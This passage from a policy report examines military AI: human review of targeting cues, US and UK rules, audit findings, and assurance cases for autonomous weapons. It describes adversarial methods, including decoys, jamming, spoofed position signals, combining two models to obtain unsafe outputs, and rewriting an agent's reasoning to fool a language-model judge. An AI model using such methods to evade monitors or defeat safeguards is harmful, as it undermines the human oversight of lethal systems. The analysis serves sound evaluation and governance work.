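*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which seventeen volunteers in virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone. As each object came into view, the AI marked it red if it judged it a target and blue if it did not. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to give their own judgement, and they knew that the AI made mistakes. One of the researchers works at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

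In poor light, the average volunteer was right 84 per cent of the time overall but only 43.5 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. The published results imply that the AI's cue alone was wrong in about one case in six, or right about 83 per cent of the time, so adding one human reviewer barely improved accuracy. Reviewers corrected more than two in five of the AI's errors, but they also gave wrong answers in roughly 7 per cent of the much more numerous cases where it was right.

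Baker and colleagues combined the volunteers' answers into simulated teams. A majority vote of eight people was right 99 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 42.6 per cent when it was wrong. Voting normally helps because people make different mistakes, but here the same marker had misled them all. When the AI was wrong, even the answers the volunteers were most sure of were right only about 58 per cent of the time. Weighting the votes by brain signals recorded before each response raised accuracy on these cases to 68.3 per cent. However, this result comes from 17 people and an analysis done afterwards, and wearing an electrode headset would be a burden for a drone crew.

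Other experiments also found that wrong advice harms performance and that time pressure makes the harm worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people compare pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answer, and then see a computer's decision. They relied more on the computer when they had less time, even though they had answered first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which also used faces, reports that performance fell steeply in every experiment when the AI was wrong. It cites early evidence that people resist wrong advice better if they decide first, and warns that its participants may have agreed with the AI too readily because their mistakes had no consequences.

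AI advice can still be useful to people in a hurry. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure reduced participants' accuracy less when they had AI help than when they worked alone. They also followed the AI more closely when rushed, which probably made its errors more harmful. Good AI advice can therefore raise a rushed team's average accuracy while making its worst cases worse, and an opponent who can trigger the AI's errors will make those cases more common.

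### When people and machines do better together

In some tasks, people working with AI outperform either alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI systems answering quiz questions. The people alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right. The teams got 81.7 per cent right, compared with the roughly 75 per cent they would have scored by always picking whichever AI teammate did best on that question. People rarely overruled the AI outright, as only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI answers. Most of the benefit came from people recognising that their own first answer was wrong and adopting a correct suggestion.

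*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a task more like checking a target file. Reviewers decided whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, and an assistant that provided citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points without significantly raising their confidence. Citations let reviewers check the assistant's answer, which a red marker does not. But the reviewers could trust that the court papers had not been written to fool the assistant.

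The closest military equivalent is DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in which officers plan responses to simulated battle problems. Breaking Defense reported that in the first experiment, software helped people deal with twice as many problems and produce three times as many valid solutions, and that the software made about as many errors as people did.

The second showed why such plans can be hard to review. An algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, but some plans were not viable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for unsuitable weather. The software generated 1.25 plans a second, by the averages in Breaking Defense (2025), so an officer who needed one minute to check each plan could review one in 75. The officer doesn't have to read them all, but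 would then rely on the software or a quick glance to select which ones to consider.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, with American, British and Canadian operators, the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute and 97 per cent of them were viable. People working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, while the winning company had carefully prepared the briefing data for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The experiment also compared software with unaided people, so it does not measure how many of the tool's 3 per cent of unviable plans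 an officer would catch. A larger experiment followed in May 2026, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions were again faster, though the analysis was still under way.

### How much a review is worth

Suppose, as an illustration, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones when they have ample time but 30 per cent when rushed, the number that get through rises from 4 to 14. Baker and colleagues' volunteers, with 2.5 seconds each, caught 43.5 per cent.

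Rushing the reviewers more than triples the errors that get through, with no change to the software. With rushed reviewers, the developers would have to cut the wrong recommendations from 20 to fewer than 6 to get back to 4 errors. Even that may not be enough, because people tend to check an accurate system less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If halving the wrong recommendations to 10 led unhurried reviewers to catch only half of them, 5 would get through instead of 4.

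The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Reviewers will notice if the software reports a tank in the middle of a lake, but they may mistake a good decoy for a real tank, just as the software does. If an opponent uses such decoys to cause all 20 errors, a reviewer who sees only the same picture as the software may catch almost none, however long they look. A second source of information, such as a radio intercept or a recent photograph from another angle, would help more.

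An armed force could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by having them check old target files that contain known errors. The same test would show whether Maven helps. Twenty errors would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 30 per cent, since reviewers would catch about 16 in the first case and 6 in the second. The test has to run at wartime speed to measure the catch rate that would apply in war.

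### Does the line between support and action track risk?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have neglected the military risks of these systems because they wrongly assume that leaving the final decision to a human preserves human judgement. In their view, such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", because an officer who picks from a ranked list never sees what the software left out. Over time, people who defer to the software may also lose the skill to do the assessment without it. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

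The opposing view is that even an imperfect review has advantages over autonomous action. It allows time for new information to arrive, involves a person who may know something the software doesn't, and means that somebody has to answer for the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also worries about rubber-stamping, but points out that nobody can call back a weapon that acts beyond the reach of its radio link. In the illustrative example, rushed reviewers still stop 6 of the 20 errors, while an autonomous system would stop none.

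Baker and colleagues' results are the best experimental support for the IAPS view, since a person was in charge of every decision but added almost nothing to the cue. The face-matching studies also support it. The cadets' results favour the other side, because in most rounds with wrong advice the cadets did not give up a correct answer to follow it. The quiz and court studies also favour that side, because people and AI together did better than people alone. Neither side has much support on responsibility. Being answerable for a death might make an officer check more carefully than a volunteer would, or make the officer afraid to overrule a machine that could turn out to be right.

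These results probably differ largely because working conditions differed. People did well when they formed their own view first or could check evidence, and badly when they had only a couple of seconds and a coloured marker. Armed forces choose many of these conditions. ARI proposes a minimum of 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. That is twice as long as Baker and colleagues gave their volunteers, but less than Horowitz and Kahn allowed to tell two kinds of aircraft apart. Five seconds may be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but not to look anything up.

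Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. This seems feasible even at the pace of the Iran campaign, since ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A force that can afford 1,000 missiles can afford 21 reviewers, so a rushed review of planned targets is often a staffing decision, whereas a crew facing an incoming missile has to rush.

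Whether a system supports a decision or acts on its own therefore shows whether a person could intervene, but not how often anyone will. A targeting tool with rushed reviewers can cause more wrongful deaths than an automatic gun that defends a ship far from civilian traffic, because the gun's limits rule out most of the ways it could kill the wrong people. If the gun were moved to a busy port, or the tool's reviewers had time and separate evidence, the gun could cause more wrongful deaths than the tool.

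## What governments require before use, and what audits find

Governments can require armed forces to decide certain matters before using a system, such as how much time reviewers get and where an automatic weapon may operate. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that engage targets an operator has selected. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a person has to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

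### The testing clauses of Directive 3000.09

The directive requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

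The definition of failure covers coding errors and human error, as well as jamming, decoys, false signals and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. A developer therefore can't excuse a wrong engagement by pointing out that the enemy caused it. "Minimising" failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a weapon doesn't have to reach the lowest possible risk by never firing.

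In 2012 the Department of Defense had required testing to "ensure" these results, and Scharre (2023) called the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, because no number of clean test runs can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient" with a number. It calls for a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement, and it makes the Pentagon's head of research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The threshold largely determines how many test runs a weapon needs.

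The phrase about realistic and practicable countermeasures is also new in the 2023 text. It means testers don't have to prepare for countermeasures that no enemy could carry out, but somebody has to judge what an enemy could do. The clause is a stronger safeguard if an opposing team finds this out by trying to defeat the system, as the Marines did with DARPA's detector.

The directive's limits on time and area depend on what the commander intends, with no fixed maximum. A drone that searches ten square kilometres for half an hour can comply, and so can one that searches a whole province for two days. The clause therefore guards against a weapon that exceeds its orders, but does little to prevent orders so broad that nobody can foresee the results.

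Jamming makes the rule on failure hard to apply. If the enemy jams the radio link, the weapon can't get further input, so it has to break off. Breaking off suits a drone circling over a road, but an air-defence battery that breaks off during a missile attack leaves the people it protects exposed. The weapon must also recognise when it has left its permitted area, and it may fail to do so if jamming has corrupted its position data.

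After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Before fielding, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That requirement makes sense because an enemy can ruin a weapon's hit rate in six weeks, as Russian jammers did with the Excalibur shell. But every change also needs tests to confirm that the critical safety features still work, and the time these take limits how fast a force can respond.

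### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

A US autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and that the programme has a plan for realistic testing. Before fielding, a similar group checks the test results, the training and the legal review, and confirms that a monitoring regime is in place.

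Many systems that act on an opponent do not go through this review. The table applies the directive's definitions to examples like those in earlier sections.

| System | Likely treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given type and attacks it | Autonomous; needs senior review |
| Drone whose pilot marks a target before software guides the final dive | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
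| Supervised battery that defends a base against incoming missiles | Autonomous; exempt from senior review |
| Jammer that chooses enemy radars by itself | Autonomous; exempt from senior review |
| Software that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive |
| Targeting software such as Maven | Outside the directive, because it is not a weapon |

A small software change can move a weapon from one row to another. An operator may select a particular column of tanks as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not count as one. If engineers updated a pilot-guided drone to look for another tank of the same type after losing the one its pilot marked, the drone would become an autonomous weapon and need senior review.

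The exemption for supervised defence has a reasonable basis, because incoming missiles leave little time to respond and a weapon guarding a fixed site operates in a known place. But Patriot in its automatic mode appears to fit the exemption, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons skip only the review by senior officials outside the programme. They still have to meet the testing requirements, and the Pentagon requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt.

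The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirements still apply, but the programme then has one fewer outside check that the tests took place.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. If only the enemy changes, the monitoring clause applies. This can lead to more tests, but the text does not require the senior officials to make a new decision. The number of times an enemy can exploit the weapon before anyone reacts therefore depends mostly on how well the monitoring works.

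### Legal review and foreseeable effects

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

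Reviewers need to know a weapon's effects in advance because the main legal rules concern effects. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. For a rifle, reviewers can study the bullet's range and the wounds it causes, which are much the same everywhere, and leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself, so reviewers have to assess how well it chooses, which depends on where it operates.

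Suppose a drone attacks 95 per cent of the tanks it encounters and 2 per cent of the tractors. In a desert battle where it encounters 100 tanks for every tractor, only about one attack in 4,750 is on a tractor. In farmland where it encounters 100 tractors for every tank, about two attacks in three are on tractors. Reviewers could reasonably approve the drone for the desert but not for the farmland, which would make the operating envelope part of the legal finding.

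The enemy can respond by moving its tanks into the farmland. The commander then loses some military advantage, but the reviewers' finding still holds because the drone is not allowed to operate there. A trick that makes the drone mistake tractors for tanks more often is more serious, because it raises the error rate above 2 per cent, possibly inside the approved area. The reviewers' conclusion then no longer describes the weapon in use. A legal review that relies on tests without an active opponent therefore has the same weakness as the tests.

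Article 36 also relies on each state to review its own weapons. The protocol provides for no inspectors and does not oblige states to publish their findings. For learned systems, states must also decide when an update makes a new weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications too, but a retrained network will get one under that rule only if somebody treats it as a modification.

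### The British rules and the UN decision

The United Kingdom's main policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, has a wider scope than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024. It covers a system's whole life and applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, including maintenance forecasters and targeting databases as well as weapons. The ministry has also appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose annual report, *Laying the Groundwork* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), describes work on governance, risk management, training and accountability for different uses of AI.

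Directive 3000.09 is narrower than the British policy but more specific about the enemy and who has to sign. The broader British scope would help in a case like the Minab school strike, where the error came through target data and decision-support software that the American directive does not cover. The American clauses are more useful for a drone that faces jammers and decoys. An armed force could adopt both. Both governments are vague about human control. The British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" is no easier to test than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both documents are internal policies that a government can change without legislation, but Britain's legal reviews are a treaty obligation because it has ratified Additional Protocol I.

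There are no international rules specifically for autonomous weapons yet. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

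The decision places no new duty on any army for now. Jammers and drones in Ukraine change within weeks, so technical standards drafted over two years could be out of date when they appear. Requirements about foreseeable effects or about limits on time and area would last longer because they don't depend on a particular technology.

### What the auditors found

The best public evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own guidance comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach, including oversight and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department has signalled that it wants the memo followed, but that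 the memo is not an instruction.

Auditors surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 officials had identified risks in using their project in operations, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets.

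The six projects whose officials identified risks are not necessarily more worrying than the other four. Every system that acts in war carries some operational risk, so a team that has found some may simply have looked for it. The other four officials said they had identified none, which could mean that their projects are harmless, that they are at an early stage, or that nobody has examined them closely.

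The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because monitoring is the main protection against an enemy who waits until testing has ended. But seven officials said monitoring would continue, and some of the projects were still in early stages. The sample is also very small. Even if auditors had drawn ten projects at random and found that three lacked a monitoring plan, the share of all projects without one could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO selected its cases from a much larger number, 378 by the Pentagon's count in February 2026, and warned that they cannot show how common the problems are.

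The survey also does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. The tenets apply to AI in general, whereas the directive's monitoring requirement is much firmer and applies to weapons, so an official who doesn't know whether a surveillance tool will have monitoring has not violated the directive. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't measure the effects of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy either.

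The findings about staff and meetings don't depend on the sample. By February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. EconoTimes adds that the working council on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The auditors also found that every part of the Pentagon in the survey had taken at least one step on governance, and that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

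The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but by 22 October it had done neither, according to NPR. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI. Without such lessons, the Pentagon is likely to repeat its mistakes in the next contract.

### The test office and the 2027 defence bill

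Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee standards for realistic testing, approve the operational test plans of major programmes, and evaluate whether weapons under its oversight have passed tests that include enemy action. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

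The Army, Navy and Air Force run most tests themselves, so testing would continue after the cut. But they also want the weapons, and the office exists to check their work. With a third of the money, the office could do only a third as many evaluations unless it made each one less thorough. It would probably keep evaluating the largest programmes and drop small, cheap ones, including many of the drones that use learned software.

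In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and give the same office the added duty of ensuring that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

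The draft also includes a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the biggest gap in the combat record. But crews may not report incidents if they expect to be blamed.

Putting the review into law would also protect it from waivers. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. On that wording, the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, because the directive is a policy rather than a law.

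On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text that combines its draft with the version the House passed in July. The section headings of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include testing provisions on deputy directors for the test office, a test and evaluation repository with regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones, standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats.

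The headings on procurement and research, which cover these provisions, do not mention the June framework for autonomous weapons or the incident repository. Either may still be in the bill, because defence bills often place such policy in later titles. A repository of test data would also be different from a repository of failures in service. The compromise was not yet law when the committee released it.

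### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, declared in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department also issued guidance in November to reform its lengthy approval processes for weapons that shoot down drones.

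The argument for this view is strong. During a year of tests, the enemy may change equipment several times, and soldiers who could have used the weapon will die. Frequent updates also shorten the time an enemy has to exploit a trick. The memo calls for feedback from operators within days and for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Experience in Ukraine supports the premise that enemies adapt within weeks.

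The argument depends on the force finding out quickly when a system fails. The memo orders measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but none of wrong engagements. If nobody records that a drone hit the wrong vehicle, faster updates won't correct the fault. The memo also calls for the latest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A force that replaced its model every month would have to gather much of its evidence again each month, and showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 100 runs a day without a failure. The force could test planning software that often, but not a weapon that needs live flights.

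### Unreliable models and unpredictable weapons

Anthropic's objection concerns frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, such as its own Claude. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei, 2026). He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and allowed that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable, and that it insisted on contracts permitting "any lawful use".

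The developer of a model has seen more of its failures than anyone else, and studies of language models that succeed on one run and fail on the next support the developer's statement about reliability. But the statement gives neither a failure rate nor the level of reliability required. It also describes the models as they were in February 2026, so it needs checking against each new generation. And it supports using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, although rushed review can be little better than no review at catching a planning tool's errors.

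In 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The argument for this ban follows from the legal rules, which depend on foreseeable effects. The ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting where, when, for how long and against what the rest may operate. The recommendations apply whatever technology the weapons use.

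The ICRC's wording covers how people use a weapon as well as how they design it, so the same drone could be lawful in the desert and prohibited in the farmland. Blanchard and colleagues object that no obvious line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones, but that is true only of the weapon considered apart from its use. Law also relies on other standards without an exact threshold, such as the ban on "excessive" harm to civilians. A more practical difficulty is that outsiders can't tell how predictable a weapon is by looking at it, and a government that wants to keep one can declare it predictable.

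### Whether existing review is enough

Others think the American rules are adequate if officials apply them. CSIS described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous" and quoted Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, as saying its fundamental approach remained sound. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The rules give this side considerable support because they already require tests against adaptive enemies, monitoring after fielding and new reviews of changed weapons.

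Human Rights Watch (2023) disagrees, calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The exemptions justify some of that doubt, because they cover cyber operations, decision support and much of air defence. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials apply the rest of the directive, because the Pentagon does not publish its reviews. The staffing of the Responsible AI Division and the proposed cut to the test office also suggest that fewer people will be available to do this work.

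### Facts and acceptable risk

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements by answering factual questions, such as how often a frontier model would attack the wrong target, how many people die because of a delay, and how fast enemies adapt. The easiest question to answer may be whether officials apply the existing rules. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, rejected, exempted and waived each year without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

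Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, or for whom. Suppose everyone agrees that fielding a drone now, instead of after six months of testing, would save 48 of the force's own soldiers but kill 60 civilians by mistake. Someone who weighs every life equally would wait, but a commander who puts the force's own soldiers first might not. Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failure as reaching "acceptable levels", which leaves this choice to officials, and the civilians who bear the risk have no part in the decision.

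Facts can still narrow the dispute. If tests against a determined opponent showed that early use would kill 5 civilians instead of 60, both people would probably field the drone, and if the figure were 600, both would probably wait. Test results could also narrow much of the argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because both accept that autonomous weapons may be needed but disagree about how reliable they must be before use. But the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on the ethical view that a machine should not decide who dies, and a lower error rate would not answer that objection.

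## How to build an assurance case for a system that acts on an opponent

An official deciding whether to approve a weapon may receive flight-test results, a red-team report, a legal opinion and a study of its operators, each about a different risk. An assurance case combines them. It breaks the general claim that the system is acceptable for its intended use into smaller claims that evidence can support or contradict. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such cases automatically, describes a hierarchy in which the lowest claims rest on concrete evidence and support the claims above them.

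*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why evidence from the test supports a claim about the system in use. Suppose the claim is that a drone doesn't attack tractors, and the evidence is that it ignored all 300 tractors on a test range. The argument must explain why those tractors resemble the ones the drone will meet, with the same loads, dirt and viewing angles. Without that explanation, a large set of test results can be mistaken for assurance.

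The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that the enemy has no thermal decoys. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a computer model of UK airspace, treats assumptions as a separate element of the case. Writing them down lets people notice when one stops being true.

### What testers usually assume

Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions, in four groups, behind 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents. They concluded that agentic AI in command and control weakens all eight. These systems plan, consult sources, use software tools and delegate work to other agents.

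| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It invents plans, and similar-looking plans can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and services is fixed | It can gain tools and further agents after approval |
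| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Small early differences grow over a long chain of steps |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour with no new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no tester specified |
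| Supervisability | A person has the knowledge, authority and time to step in | It works faster than people can follow, in ways they may not understand |

An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It might also propose moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A tester who files both under "reassign a unit" and checks only the first will miss the dangerous one. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on composability in which attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time when they used two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone.

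Most of these weaknesses were inferred from descriptions of the methods and systems, without testing agents in the field. Armed forces may also have better methods that they keep secret. The conclusion is therefore limited to the public record, which cannot support a broad claim that a planning agent will behave acceptably.

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims and think evidence could support some of them as methods mature. An agent may be acceptable for one stated role in one stated setting. Testers may be able to recognise an unsafe plan from its steps, even when the final answer looks fine. Software can check the most consequential actions against written rules before they happen. Testers can also measure how much results vary between runs, which they need to know to tell a real change from noise.

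Judging an agent's steps is harder in war. Testers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence that text could exploit this. Richard and colleagues recommend such judges for exploration and for sorting cases, not for certification. They do not assess supervisability, which requires experiments on people, like those with the West Point cadets.

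### An interceptor with a defined airspace

More of these assumptions can hold for a simpler system. For example, an interceptor might protect a supply depot from small attack drones. A radar detects an object, the interceptor takes off, and a learned classifier checks the object through a camera. If the classifier labels it a small drone, the interceptor rams it. The crew can stop an attack but does not approve each one, so this is an autonomous weapon system.

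The system's operating envelope is a cylinder of air around the depot, 2 kilometres in radius and 150 metres high, during a declared alert. The classifier does not learn in service, the interceptor keeps no memory between flights, and its radio links and objective are fixed. The list in the study by Richard and colleagues is still a useful check, although the study does not cover such systems.

The enemy weakens two of the assumptions. Testers cannot specify the inputs, because the enemy chooses what to fly at the depot. Test results can also go out of date when the enemy builds a new decoy, even though the interceptor has not changed and so nobody has declared a change. Supervision is also doubtful, since a chase may last only a few seconds.

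The top claim needs to be more specific than "The interceptor is safe." *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, recommends naming the software version, the tasks, the operating domain, the authority structure and the criteria for acceptable risk. The claim might be that version 3, run by a trained crew inside the cylinder during an alert, keeps risk to people below a stated level and stops a stated share of attackers, given the drones, decoys and jammers known on a stated date.

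Four smaller claims support it. The interceptor stays within its limits, spares crewed aircraft, resists decoys and behaves safely when communications fail.

To check that the interceptor always turns back at the edge of its permitted cylinder of airspace, testers fly targets out in every direction and let the pursuit software chase them, in strong winds and with a weakened motor. They then repeat the flights with false satellite signals. These tests may show only that the interceptor stays within the limits as it calculates them. If a false signal shifts its calculated position, the cylinder shifts too. A two-minute battery is a useful second limit because no signal can extend it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly separates claims that hold only inside defined boundaries from claims that rest on restricting what a system can do.

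**Sparing crewed aircraft.** Helicopters, crop sprayers and paragliders are among the few aircraft that fly below 150 metres. Testers fly such aircraft through the cylinder while the interceptors stay on the ground with their software running, and count how often the system would have attacked. Some should have their transponders switched off. The test is weak because testers are least likely to fly the aircraft in most danger, such as a damaged helicopter making an emergency landing with no working transponder. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was such a case.

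**Resisting decoys.** An opposing team gets several weeks to take an interceptor apart and try to fool it by any method it chooses. Testers count the interceptors wasted and any attacks on harmless objects. An enemy can keep devising decoys after the test ends, so no test can show that the interceptor will resist all of them. The claim therefore has to be narrower, for example that known decoys draw no more than one interceptor in five, and that no decoy can draw an interceptor below 20 metres, where it could hit people or vehicles. Flight software can enforce the height limit without recognising a decoy.

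**Behaving safely when communications fail.** Testers cut each radio link, and then all of them, at every stage of a flight. They also send delayed and corrupted messages, because a poor link can be harder for the interceptor to handle than a dead one. When the link fails, the interceptor breaks off and lands in a fenced area. This is safe for passers-by, but an enemy who learns of it can protect its drones by jamming the link, which leaves the depot exposed. The army could let the interceptor finish a chase that is nearly over, which would move some of the risk from the depot to the passers-by. Otherwise the depot needs a second defence, such as nets or guns.

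Each claim also needs a stated doubt and an event that cancels approval.

| Claim | Remaining doubt | Event that cancels approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within limits | False position signals that drift too slowly to notice | An interceptor leaves the cylinder, or its position error exceeds the allowance |
| Spares crewed aircraft | Rare aircraft and emergencies | The system selects a crewed aircraft, even if the crew stops the attack |
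| Resists decoys | Tricks that no tester tried | More than one interceptor in five goes to decoys, or one attacks something harmless |
| Behaves safely when communications fail | Forged commands and partial failures | An interceptor without a link fails to break off |

### A counter-drone laser in Texas and New Mexico

A safety argument of this kind can succeed and still leave a gap, as one did for a US counter-drone laser. People operate the laser, so it is comparable to the interceptor in its safeguards but not in its autonomy.

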